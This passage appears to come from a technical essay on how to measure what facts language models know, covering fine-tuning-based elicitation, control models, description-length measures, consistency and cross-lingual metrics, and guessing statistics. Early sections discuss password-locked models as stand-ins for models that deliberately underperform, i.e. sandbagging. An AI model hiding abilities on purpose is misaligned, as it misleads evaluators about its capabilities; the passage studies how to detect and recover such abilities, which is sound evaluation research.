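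One demonstration is unlikely to have taught these models to program, especially since they could already do it when given the password. Greenblatt and colleagues also checked whether further training of any kind would undo the lock, by fine-tuning the models on the weak model's poor answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, which surprised them, but the effect could explain at most a fraction of the recovery.

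The lock might have been unrealistically easy to undo, because the researchers had added it to finished models by fine-tuning. So they also trained small models from scratch with a lock, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but still only a small amount.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on other password-locked models. According to its summary, fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the start of the model's answer for it both did reasonably well, while directly altering the model's activations was ineffective. This is awkward for evaluators because, of these methods, fine-tuning also has the most room to supply new knowledge.

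### Why a single fact is different

The locked models had learned a single habit of answering badly whenever the password was missing, so a demonstration that broke the habit for one problem could break it for all of them. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and that training on one group of MMLU subjects often unlocked other groups, though less evenly. This happened even when each area had its own password.

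A model that knows where hundreds of bands made their debut but cannot recall that Oasis made theirs at the Boardwalk probably doesn't have a habit of this kind. A demonstration about Blur's first gig can show the model that the answer should be the name of a venue, but not which venue Oasis played. A demonstration specifically about the missing fact would have to name the Boardwalk, which would give the answer away.

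Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe two simplified learning problems that clarify the contrast. In one, the model only has to learn which of several rules applies. The expected answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which kind of answer is wanted for every later sum. If there are $m$ equally likely rules, that example removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty.

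In the other problem, the model has to meet every item separately. If training examples come at random from $n$ items, the expected number of examples needed to cover them all is

$$n\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1n\right) \approx n\ln n.$$

For 1,000 unrelated facts, the sum comes to about 7,500 examples. Donoway and colleagues offer these problems as illustrations, not as exact accounts of how neural networks learn. Still, recovering a locked ability is more like the first problem, and teaching a model a collection of facts is more like the second.

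Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about models that deliberately underperform, because abilities hidden on purpose may be unusually easy to recover.

Fine-tuning can still reveal particular facts if the same obstacle blocks many of them. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models can learn facts in one form of request and separately learn how to retrieve facts through another. A small amount of training on a form improved retrieval of facts that had never appeared in it. If a model fails on the Boardwalk because it has trouble with reverse questions in general, practice with such questions about other bands might fix it. The size of this effect varies with what the model already knows about the form of request, so it may differ between models.

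### Testing facts that the training left out

The first control is to fine-tune on one set of facts and test on another. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) report results with and without this control in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, using ten prompts with different worked examples. They called a fact "Unknown" if the model never answered correctly, and grouped the other facts by how reliably it did.

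They then fine-tuned versions of the model on different mixtures of facts. After 50 passes through the training data, every version answered all its training questions correctly, including those the original model had failed on all 170 attempts. A tester who reused the training questions would have concluded that the model knew all the answers. But accuracy on Unknown facts left out of training never rose above 3.2 per cent in the versions trained on a single category of facts or on the natural mixture.

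The table shows the percentage of left-out facts that three of these versions got right. A fact is "highly known" if the original model's most likely answer was right with all ten prompts, "maybe known" if that answer was right with only some of them, and "weakly known" if the right answer turned up only in random samples.

| Fine-tuning | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
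| On "maybe known" facts, stopped early | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| On Unknown facts, stopped early | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| On Unknown facts, 50 passes | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. The model also took much longer to fit Unknown facts than known ones, which suggests that it had difficulty learning new facts this way. The study covered only one model, though, and its strict category of Unknown facts may contain a few that the model had encoded but couldn't recall with these prompts.

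The last row shows that fine-tuning can make elicitation fail. Once the model had memorised the Unknown facts, it lost access to many others, including over 40 per cent of those it had known best. The original model may have known a fact that is missing after fine-tuning, so evaluators should keep a record of what that model answered correctly.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for biological terms and their identifiers, which make a useful test because they are hard to guess from the terms' names. After fine-tuning on other pairs, the model got 5.8 per cent of the left-out pairs right that it had previously got wrong. Nearly all of the improvement came from the 40 terms, out of 378, whose identifiers the original model could sometimes produce when the researchers sampled its answers very randomly.

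Sampling the model before fine-tuning therefore gives an evaluator extra evidence. If the original model occasionally names the Boardwalk, its success after training on other bands looks more like better recall. If it never does in hundreds of attempts, the evaluator should look harder for another explanation.

### Left-out facts that a model can guess

Keeping the test facts out of the training data would be enough if a model could learn nothing about one fact from another. Researchers who searched for better prompts in the years after Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA relied on this assumption when they chose prompts using one set of facts and tested them on another. Learning that Dante was born in Florence, for example, should not help anyone work out where John Donne was born.

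Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that the assumption was wrong. They trained a simple classifier, with no language model behind it, on the facts used to choose prompts. It learned only which words in a name went with which answers. It got 24.6 per cent of LAMA right, and 62.0 per cent of the questions about manufacturers, having learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. On some relations, always giving the most common answer worked well. For example, Antarctica was the correct answer to 72 per cent of the questions about which continent a place is on.

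Zhong and colleagues developed OptiPrompt, a method that adjusts the numbers representing the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. It raised the LAMA score of BERT, an early language model, from 31.1 per cent with hand-written prompts to 48.6 per cent. To see how much of this the prompts had supplied, the researchers ran the method on a copy of BERT with random parameters, which had never learned anything. OptiPrompt still found prompts that made the copy produce some correct answers, mostly by getting it to repeat the most common answer.

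Zhong and colleagues then split the benchmark into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if at least one of three models without BERT's stored knowledge could predict it from the training facts, and hard if none of them could. OptiPrompt gained 34 points over hand-written prompts on the easy facts (from 41.5 to 75.6 per cent) and about 9 points on the hard ones (from 24.3 to 33.0). The gain on hard facts is better evidence that OptiPrompt revealed stored knowledge, though they acknowledge that some hard facts may be predictable in ways their three models missed. BERT may also have known many of the easy facts, so discarding all of them would be too strict.

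Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still described it as unclear whether optimised prompts did better because they leaked new knowledge into the model. Some of them may instead do better because they resemble the model's original training text more closely than a hand-written prompt does, which would make them a legitimate way to reveal a fact.

Modern models can make more sophisticated inferences about left-out facts. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, invented new relations by replacing the answers to old ones with arbitrary labels, so that Paris, for instance, was paired with "crab". They fine-tuned 11 models on some of the pairs without explaining the rule, then tested them on left-out subjects that shared an original answer with subjects in the training set. If the original relation was the country a city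 is in, a model that knew Lyon was in France might pair Lyon with "crab" too.

Models often got left-out facts right when a linear probe could easily read the original relation from their activations. No model could have already known that Lyon went with "crab", because the researchers had just made that up. The success would come from combining what the model already knew about France with a new rule from fine-tuning. A good score on left-out facts therefore does not prove that the model had already stored those facts.

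### A control that never saw the facts

The second control is to run the same elicitation procedure on a model that has never seen the tested facts. Any improvement in that model's score must come from patterns in the training examples, better guessing or learning the answer format. Only a larger improvement in the tested model suggests that elicitation revealed knowledge the model already had.

Zhong and colleagues' random copy of BERT is an extreme version of this control, and probably too weak. An untrained model will miss patterns that a trained one would pick up, and they found signs that the prompts exploited the training facts better with the real BERT. A better control would match the tested model in size and general ability but be trained on data without the relevant facts. A developer could train one with the documents removed, at considerable expense. An outside tester might have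 to settle for an older model and facts about events after its training ended.

Either way, the tester has to check that the facts are new to the control. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes such a check before an experiment on teaching facts. Six models correctly answered between 3.8 and 6.0 per cent of 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. In experiments on single facts, the researchers also dropped any fact the model already got right. A wrong answer to one question is weak evidence that a fact is absent, as the recall failures reported by Calderon and colleagues show, so a careful tester would ask about each fact in several ways.

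This control would not catch the "crab" problem if the control model also lacked the background knowledge. A control model that had never learned where Lyon was would gain nothing, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the tested model had already stored Lyon's label. Ideally, then, the control model should know the related facts and lack only the ones under test, but this is hard to arrange for real facts about the world.

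### How much information the training had to add

The third control compares how much training the two models need. If the tested model needs only ten examples and the control needs thousands to do equally well, the tested model probably had most of the knowledge already. But the number of examples can mislead, because some examples contain much more information than others. The locked models needed a few hundred examples on MMLU, although they could already answer the questions when given the password. The correct choice among four options contains at most 2 bits of information, so 300 of them contain at most 600 bits, and a single long program may contain as much.

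Donoway and colleagues therefore count bits with a quantity they call excess description length, or EDL. Just before the model trains on example $i$, the researcher records its loss $\ell_i$, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that it gives to the right answer. After training on $n$ examples, the final model has an average loss of $L_{\text{test}}$ on new ones. Then

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i - nL_{\text{test}}.$$

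Suppose two models both start with a loss of 5 bits per example and end with a loss of 1 after 100 examples. The first model's loss drops to 1 after five examples, so its losses add up to $5\times5+95\times1=120$ bits and its EDL is 20. The second model's loss falls steadily and averages 3 bits, so its losses add up to 300 bits and its EDL is 200. Both models reach the same final loss, but the second had to take ten times as much useful information from the training data.

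*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of models and found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. A related study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limited how much of the model could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent.

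Limiting the number of trained parameters could be useful for factual tests because it restricts how much knowledge training can supply. If each parameter stores 16 bits, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits. At 10 bits per fact, they can store at most 160 facts, so a gain of 500 facts could not come from memorising separate answers. It could still come from learning a simple pattern, such as looking for the manufacturer's name in a car's name.

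EDL has a similar limitation because it counts only information that helps with new examples. A model that memorises unrelated facts can therefore have an EDL near zero, as it would if the labels were random. The result also depends on the training method. Early gains may come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer to reduce this effect. No fixed number of bits separates revealing knowledge from teaching it, so the comparison with a control is still necessary.

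### An example with a control

In a hypothetical experiment, an evaluator fine-tunes two similar models on the debut venues of 500 bands and tests them on 1,000 other bands. Before fine-tuning, the control model had been trained on data containing none of these facts. The figures in the table are invented percentages of the 1,000 test facts.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
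|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 40 | 70 | 30 points |
| Control | 5 | 10 | 5 points |

The simplest estimate is that fine-tuning revealed $30-5=25$ points, or 250 facts. This assumes that guessing and patterns helped both models equally. They might have helped the tested model less, because it had fewer wrong answers to correct. The control gained 5 of the 95 points it was missing, and the same proportion of the tested model's missing 60 points would be only about 3. Guessing and patterns might instead have helped the tested model more, if it was better at learning that bands from one city tend to start in the same few clubs. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 25 points.

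To test the estimate, the evaluator could exclude the 100 facts that the control got right after fine-tuning and measure the tested model's gain on the other 900. If that gain were still close to 30 points, shared patterns probably wouldn't explain most of it. If it were much smaller, the evaluator should lower the estimate.

The evaluator may then credit the tested model with the 40 per cent it knew before fine-tuning, and with recalling roughly another 25 per cent once training on *other* facts had helped it. The second figure applies only to the facts as a group. If the model newly answered 300 questions and lost none, about 50 of those answers might be due to patterns or luck, and the evaluator cannot tell which ones from the total. Before crediting the model with the Boardwalk answer in particular, the evaluator would want separate evidence, such as the original model occasionally naming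 it in repeated samples. The model gets no credit for what it says after fine-tuning about the 500 bands in the training data.

If the control had also gained 30 points, the evaluator would have no grounds for saying that fine-tuning revealed stored facts. Someone worried about misuse might still care about the tested model's 70 per cent, because an attacker with the same training examples could produce the same model. The evaluator should report what an attacker can build separately from what the original model knew.

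## What does a consistency requirement measure, and what does it miss?

Under the consistency rule, one failure is enough to lose credit, so evaluators have to check that the failure means something. The argument for the rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- Equivalent questions ask for the same fact.
- Anyone who knows a fact can use it however someone asks for it.
- So failing one equivalent question counts against knowing the fact.

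The second premise often fails for people. A woman with an actor's name on the tip of her tongue can't produce it, but she may know its first letter and will pick it out of a list at once. Most people would say she knows the name but can't recall it at the moment. If the premise means that people who know a fact never fail to produce it, she is a counterexample.

The weaker claim that people who know a fact can usually produce it still holds. A failure is therefore evidence against knowledge. Its strength depends on the question, but the consistency rule treats strong and weak evidence alike. Suppose people who don't know a fact fail a question 95 per cent of the time. If people who know it fail 5 per cent of the time, one failure multiplies the odds against knowledge by 19. If they fail half the time, one failure multiplies the odds by only 1.9.

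The philosopher Colin Radford raised a different problem in *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966). He described a French Canadian who insists that he knows no English history. When a friend gets him to guess the year Elizabeth I died, he correctly answers 1603, a date he had learned at school and forgotten learning. Radford concluded that this man, now often called the unconfident examinee, knew the date although he did not believe his own answer.

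The examinee can produce the date but fails if the test is to say whether he knows it. His answer came from having learned the date, so it was not luck, though someone could object that he has only a trace of a memory, since he would never have relied on it. An evaluator who counts a model's stated confidence as one of the equivalent routes has, in effect, rejected Radford's view that the examinee knows the date.

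### Definitions that require robustness

*Defining Knowledge* adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Two of them require a model to be right about more than the fact itself.

| Definition, with a philosopher who holds it | What the model needs in order to know a true statement | Does it require robustness? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | It believes the statement and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | Yes, without exceptions |
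| Predictive accuracy (Austin) | The same, but only with high probability and only for relevant statements | Yes, with exceptions |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | It believes the statement and has a justification | No |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | It believes the statement because it aims at the truth | No |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | Its store of knowledge includes the statement | No |

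The first two definitions cover rewording because a paraphrase follows from the original statement. Anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France must also believe that France's capital is Paris. The first four of the five definitions require belief, which for a model means high confidence in the statement compared with its alternatives, so the unconfident examinee would fail all four.

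A small test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the same paper shows how strict Sartwell's definition is. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Because these answers contradict each other, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals by Sartwell's definition. It does know this by Austin's, because it is nearly always true that mammals do not lay eggs. Many people who know what a platypus is would give the same four answers.

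The paper also reports a survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers. Among the philosophers, 62 per cent agreed with the definition based on intellectual virtue, while 49 per cent disagreed with the true-belief definition and 60 per cent disagreed with the one based on predictive accuracy. The disagreement with the true-belief definition is only weak evidence against robustness, because the survey did not mention that this definition requires a model to believe everything that follows from a fact.

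Consistency can be evidence of knowledge even under the definitions that do not require it. Definitions that require justification or intellectual virtue rule out lucky guesses, and a model that gives the same right answer to ten different wordings of a question is less likely to be guessing.

### Two ways to calculate it

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. A model fills the gap in sentences such as "Homeland premiered on __" and "Homeland originally aired on __", choosing from a list of possible answers. If there are $n$ patterns for a fact, they make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and

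$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{pairs with the same answer}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A model's answers can be consistent without being right. Elazar and colleagues separately report the share of facts that a model gets right with every pattern, which is the share that the consistency rule would credit.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, included correctness in the measure. They asked each question once and then repeated it as 20 multiple-choice questions. The options were the model's own first answer, three distractors and "unsure". The model's consistency on that question is the share of the 20 in which it chose its first answer again. They then calculated the net consistently correct rate,

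$$\text{NCCR} = CR \times C_{\text{correct}} - WR \times C_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $CR$ and $WR$ are the shares of right and wrong first answers, and $C_{\text{correct}}$ and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ are the model's average consistency on each. The result runs from −1, for a model that always repeats wrong answers, to 1, for a model that always repeats right ones.

The table applies both measures to an imaginary model's answers about where four bands played their first gigs. X and Y are wrong venues.

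| Band | First wording | Second wording | Third wording | Pairs that agree | First answer repeated in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 1 | Right | Right | Right | 3 of 3 | 20 of 20 |
| Band 2 | Right | Right | X | 1 of 3 | 12 of 20 |
| Band 3 | X | X | X | 3 of 3 | 18 of 20 |
| Band 4 | X | Y | Right | 0 of 3 | 6 of 20 |

Seven of the 12 pairs agree, so agreement is 58 per cent. Half of the first answers are right, with an average consistency of $(1.0+0.6)/2=0.8$, and half are wrong, with an average of $(0.9+0.3)/2=0.6$. The NCCR is therefore $0.5\times0.8-0.5\times0.6=0.10$.

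If the model had given the right venue for Band 3 every time it gave X, agreement would stay at 58 per cent, but the NCCR would rise to $0.75\times0.833-0.25\times0.3=0.55$.

The NCCR can give the same score to models that would be very different to use, because it subtracts consistently wrong answers from consistently right ones. A model with 50 per cent consistently right answers and 40 per cent consistently wrong ones scores 0.10, and so does a model with 10 per cent consistently right answers that otherwise declines to reply. The NCCR also gives partial credit, so two facts at half consistency count as much as one at full consistency. The consistency rule would reject both half-consistent facts if its threshold were more than half.

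### Agreement without truth

The table sorts Elazar and colleagues' results by the three rules for crediting knowledge. The models are old and small, but every column is based on the same facts and wordings. The figures are percentages, rounded to whole numbers.

| System | Right with the standard wording | Right with at least one wording | Right with every wording | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
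| BERT-large | 48 | 66 | 30 | 61 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 42 | 59 | 24 | 52 |
| Always the most common answer | 23 | 23 | 23 | 100 |

BERT-large is credited with knowing 30, 48 or 66 per cent of these facts, depending on the rule. The last row shows a program that ignores the subject of the question and, for instance, gives the same birthplace for everyone. Its answers agree perfectly across wordings, and its score for getting every wording right is not far below ALBERT's.

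Real models also repeat errors. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger for all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues list, although the answer is in the product's name. Still, a model's answers tend to agree more often when it knows the fact. When BERT-large got a fact right with at least one wording, its answers agreed in 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 48 per cent when it got the fact wrong with every wording.

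That link may not hold if developers train a model to give consistent answers. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to make the same predictions across different wordings of three kinds of fact, then tested it on 25 others. When they combined this with ordinary language training, agreement between wordings rose from 58 to 64 per cent and accuracy rose slightly. When they left the ordinary training out, agreement rose to 81 per cent but accuracy fell from 46 to 17 per cent. Agreement alone would be a poor target for developers to optimise.

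Zheng and colleagues think a good model should be inconsistent when it is wrong, since users can take inconsistency as a sign that the answer is unreliable. Each of the 26 models they tested was usually more consistent on its right answers than on its wrong ones, but the models that were most consistent on right answers were also most consistent on wrong ones, with a correlation of about 0.8 in two of three prompt settings. Larger models repeated their wrong answers more, including on questions about future events and invented people, which no model could have learned about. The method may exaggerate this a little, because when the first answer was wrong, the options did not have to include the right one, so a model that would have switched to it may have had no chance to do so.

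Other researchers count agreement only where the answer is right. *UniArk* (2024) reports this figure alongside ordinary agreement. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and calculates the share that it also judges correctly in another language. Claims that the model gets wrong in both languages therefore don't raise its score. But because the measure starts from correct English answers, it misses any claim that a model judges correctly only in another language, such as Japanese.

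### Agreement across languages

Agreement among paraphrases is the easiest to achieve because the names, language and type of answer stay the same. Zheng and colleagues' multiple-choice questions test agreement across formats, but they also require the model to handle a list of options. Asking in another language changes the names as well as the grammar.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested factual recall in 13 languages. When asked directly, the model answered 66.5 per cent of questions correctly in English but only 39.3 per cent in Japanese. The Japanese figure rose to 52.6 per cent when the model reasoned in Japanese before answering, and to 70.6 per cent when it could choose which language to reason in before answering in Japanese. The model had probably stored many of the facts it missed when working only in Japanese.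 Under a rule requiring consistency across languages, it would get no credit for them, which is reasonable as a measure of how well it serves Japanese speakers but misleading as a measure of what it has encoded.

Diskind and colleagues also asked whether better methods make answers more consistent or only more accurate. Two right answers to the same question should match, so any gain in accuracy tends to raise agreement too. To separate the effects, they sorted pairs of answers in two languages into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. They then calculated how much agreement a new method would produce if it changed only the size of each group:

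$$\text{expected agreement} = \sum_{s} P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree}\mid s)\,P_{\text{new}}(s),$$

where $s$ stands for the group.

Suppose both answers are right in 40 per cent of pairs, only one is right in 30 per cent and both are wrong in 30 per cent. The answers always match in the first group, never in the second and 20 per cent of the time in the third, so overall agreement is 46 per cent. A new method changes the groups to 60, 20 and 20 per cent. If pairs of wrong answers still matched 20 per cent of the time, agreement would be $60+0+4=64$ per cent. If it is 70 per cent, the change in accuracy does not explain the other 6 points.

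Diskind and colleagues found an unexplained gain of this size when models explored each question in a set of languages and combined the results. They call it an intrinsic gain in consistency. In the invented example, however, the extra 6 points can only come from pairs of wrong answers, which now match half the time instead of a fifth of the time. In the real data, some of the gain may come from correct answers that used different names for the same thing and that an automatic judge had earlier failed to match, a kind of error they acknowledge. Much of the rest probably comes from models making the same mistake in more languages.

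### Producing an answer and judging it

A model can also be inconsistent by producing one answer and approving another. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) reported that even the best models of the time often did this.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how the disagreement arises by teaching eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist. The models learned to judge statements about a fact before they could produce it. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. More training on a fact narrowed the gap in most models. A model that judges a fact correctly but fails to produce it may therefore have only partly learned the fact or begun to lose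 it.

They also changed the answers in the training data partway through. The models switched to producing the new answer but approved both the old and new answers when asked about each separately. An evaluator who only asked whether the new answer was right would have found perfect agreement between producing and judging. A model should also have to reject wrong answers to pass on the judging route.

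Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps in commercial models. For the scores of NBA basketball games from 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted 80 per cent of right scores and rejected 88 per cent of wrong ones. Suppose two friends disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to check their version. If the two judgements are independent, the model will accept only the right score in about 70 per cent of cases ($0.80\times0.88$), only the wrong score in 2.4 per cent, both in about 10 per cent and neither in about 18 per cent.

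Some disagreement between producing and judging is harmless. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a question that asks for a noble gas, which has seven right answers. A good judge should rate all seven highly, but a model that produces one answer at a time has to divide its probability among them. Likewise, a judge should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", though a model will mostly produce the more common term. A model may give a right answer a low probability because it gives another right answer a higher one, so tests that compare producing with judging need questions with only one right answer.

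### Which routes are equivalent?

The first premise of the argument, that equivalent questions ask for the same fact, is true by definition. But an evaluator has to decide which questions are equivalent, and a mistake can make a model that knows a fact look inconsistent.

To build ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues removed faulty paraphrases by hand from an older, automatically built collection, and graduate students agreed that 95.5 per cent of the patterns they checked were true paraphrases. Even so, BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in __" with Amsterdam, but "Adriaan Pauw is native to __" with Madagascar. Writers often use "native to" for plants and animals, which may be why the model produced the name of an island famous for its wildlife. The error shows that the model is sensitive to wording, but it is weak evidence that the model doesn't know where Pauw was born.

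Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, found further faults in ParaRel. It listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, a games console, but treated the question as having only one answer. They removed these and other duplicates, about 1,270 of 23,097 entries. Some of the remaining answers overlapped, so a model that gave "Glasgow" in one wording and "Scotland" in another would count as inconsistent. Yet both can be true of the same person, and Elazar and colleagues themselves say that a city and its country do not contradict each other. Some patterns also produced awkward sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Both problems affected the measured consistency of every model that Hagström and colleagues tested.

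Supporters of a consistency requirement argue that a model should cope with mildly awkward questions. That is a fair demand of a product, since users write such questions. But awkward wording is less useful for testing whether the model has a fact at all.

Elazar and colleagues left out reverse questions because many have more than one right answer. For example, thousands of people were born in Amsterdam. Even when both directions have a single answer, the two answers are different things, such as a band and a venue, so an evaluator can only check whether both are right. Models also do worse on reverse questions, so failing one is weaker evidence of ignorance than failing a direct question.

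Names can keep a question and its translation from testing the same knowledge. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models hardly ever recall a fact consistently in two languages if they do not connect the names of the people or things involved. For example, a model that knows where a painter was born might fail the question in Japanese because it does not recognise her name in Japanese script.

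Comparing answers across languages is also difficult. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) describes converting all answers to English names before measuring how much they differ. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) instead compares each answer with a reference answer in the same language, because models may be less reliable at comparing answers across languages. With the first method, answers about people's occupations differed more between languages (0.41, where zero means identical) than answers about capital cities (0.13). Some of the extra variation may be harmless, since a person can be both a lawyer and a politician but a country usually has one capital.

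Random variation can also look like a difference between languages. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, attribute much of this difference to answers that vary more in the second language than in the one where the model learned the fact. Combining several answers improved the transfer of knowledge between languages by up to 12 points. A single wrong answer in Japanese may therefore be due to chance.

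Evaluators can screen questions and wordings before using them. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes a test built from questions on related facts. A second model answered each question without seeing the explanation behind it, and the researchers kept the question only if the answers matched. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes any that the second model finds too hard, so the remaining set may be too easy. Evaluators could also give each wording to people who certainly know the fact. If these people often fail with one wording, a model's failure with it is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact.

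### Separating the method from the knowledge

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they measured personality. Two questionnaires may give similar results because they measure the same trait, or because some people tend to agree with any statement. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations.

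For language models, the traits could be knowledge of music and knowledge of medicine, and the methods could be direct questions and multiple choice. Suppose an evaluator tests 50 models on all four combinations of trait and method and finds these correlations between their scores (the numbers are invented).

| | Music, direct | Medicine, direct | Music, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, direct | 0.60 | | |
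| Music, multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.20 | |
| Medicine, multiple choice | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The two music tests correlate at 0.50, and so do the two medicine tests. This is encouraging, because tests that differ in both subject and method correlate at only 0.20. But Campbell and Fiske would want the same-subject correlations to be the highest in the table, and they are not. The two direct tests correlate at 0.60 and the two multiple-choice tests at 0.55, although each pair covers two subjects. A model's score here depends at least as much on how well it handles the format as on what it knows about the subject.

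A consistency requirement checks whether different ways of asking for a fact give the same result, but not whether tests of unrelated facts give similar results because they share a format. Campbell and Fiske called agreement between very similar methods reliability, and took agreement between very different methods as a sign of validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to. By that standard, agreement among ten paraphrases of a direct question mostly shows that the direct question is reliable. There is better evidence that a model knows the fact if it also completes a source passage correctly and rejects wrong answers, because these tasks differ more than paraphrases do.

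The choice of models also affects the matrix. If the 50 models differ mainly in size, the largest will do best on all four tests and every correlation will be high. The evaluator would learn more from models of similar size with different training, such as some trained mostly on medical journals and others trained mostly on music magazines.

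## How do guessing, noise and the number of routes bias each rule?

Adding a route to a best-case test can only raise a model's score. The new route may succeed on a fact that every other route missed, but it can't take away credit the model already has. Adding a route to a consistency test can only lower the score, because it gives the model one more way to fail. If $r'$ is the new route, then

$$\max_{r \in R \cup \{r'\}} g(r) \ge \max_{r \in R} g(r), \qquad \min_{r \in S \cup \{r'\}} g(r) \le \min_{r \in S} g(r).$$

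The same model could get a best-case score of 80 per cent from three routes and 90 per cent from thirty, so neither score means much unless the evaluator lists the routes. The number of routes also affects how much luck matters, because each route gives a guessing model another chance to be right and a knowledgeable model another chance to make a mistake.

### Ten questions about one fact

Suppose an evaluator writes ten four-option questions about where Oasis played its first gig and takes one answer to each. A model that guesses at random has a 25 per cent chance on each question, so its chance of getting at least one right is

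$$1-0.75^{10} \approx 0.94.$$

The best-case rule would almost always credit this model with a fact it doesn't know. A reliable model that answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time has the opposite problem. Its chance of getting all ten right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

so the consistency rule would refuse it credit 40 per cent of the time.

Taking eight answers per route and requiring at least five to be correct makes both errors less likely. The table gives the percentage chance of each result, assuming all answers are independent.

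| Number of routes | Guesser passes at least one (one answer each) | Guesser passes at least one (eight answers each) | Reliable model passes all (one answer each) | Reliable model passes all (eight answers each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2.7 | 95 | over 99.9 |
| 2 | 44 | 5.4 | 90 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 76 | 13 | 77 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 94 | 24 | 60 | 99.6 |
| 20 | over 99 | 43 | 36 | 99.3 |

With ten routes, the guesser still gets best-case credit about 24 per cent of the time. Requiring seven right answers out of eight would cut this to 0.4 per cent, but the reliable model would then pass all ten routes only 55 per cent of the time, so the two rules may need different thresholds.

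A model can often guess correctly more than one time in four. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes instructions for rating how easy a task is to guess that distinguish uninformed guessing from "semi-informed guessing from surface features". If a model can rule out two of the four venues, it has a 36 per cent chance of getting at least five out of eight on one route, and a 99 per cent chance of doing so on at least one of ten routes.

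The chance of a lucky pass also differs between routes. In the table of six routes to the Boardwalk, a model answering freely would rarely guess the venue, but the probe only had to score the Boardwalk above a wrong venue in most of eight comparisons. If a probe gave random scores to the Boardwalk and eight other venues, the Boardwalk would be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to ninth, so it would beat at least five of the others 44 per cent of the time. An evaluator who included that probe in a best-case test would credit a model with knowing nearly half of all facts even if it knew none of them.

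Faulty questions mainly hurt the consistency rule. If 2 per cent of questions had a wrong answer marked correct, about 18 per cent of facts would have at least one such question among their ten, and a model that knew everything would lose credit for those facts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken. By the same reasoning, evaluators should inspect any question that every strong model fails.

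### Lucky answers that never change

Repeated sampling filters out lucky guesses only if the guesses vary from one answer to the next. A model might never have learned where Oasis played their first gig but name the Boardwalk every time, because that is the Manchester club it most associates with new bands. Eight right answers would then show that the model has a strong tendency to answer "the Boardwalk", but not that it learned the fact.

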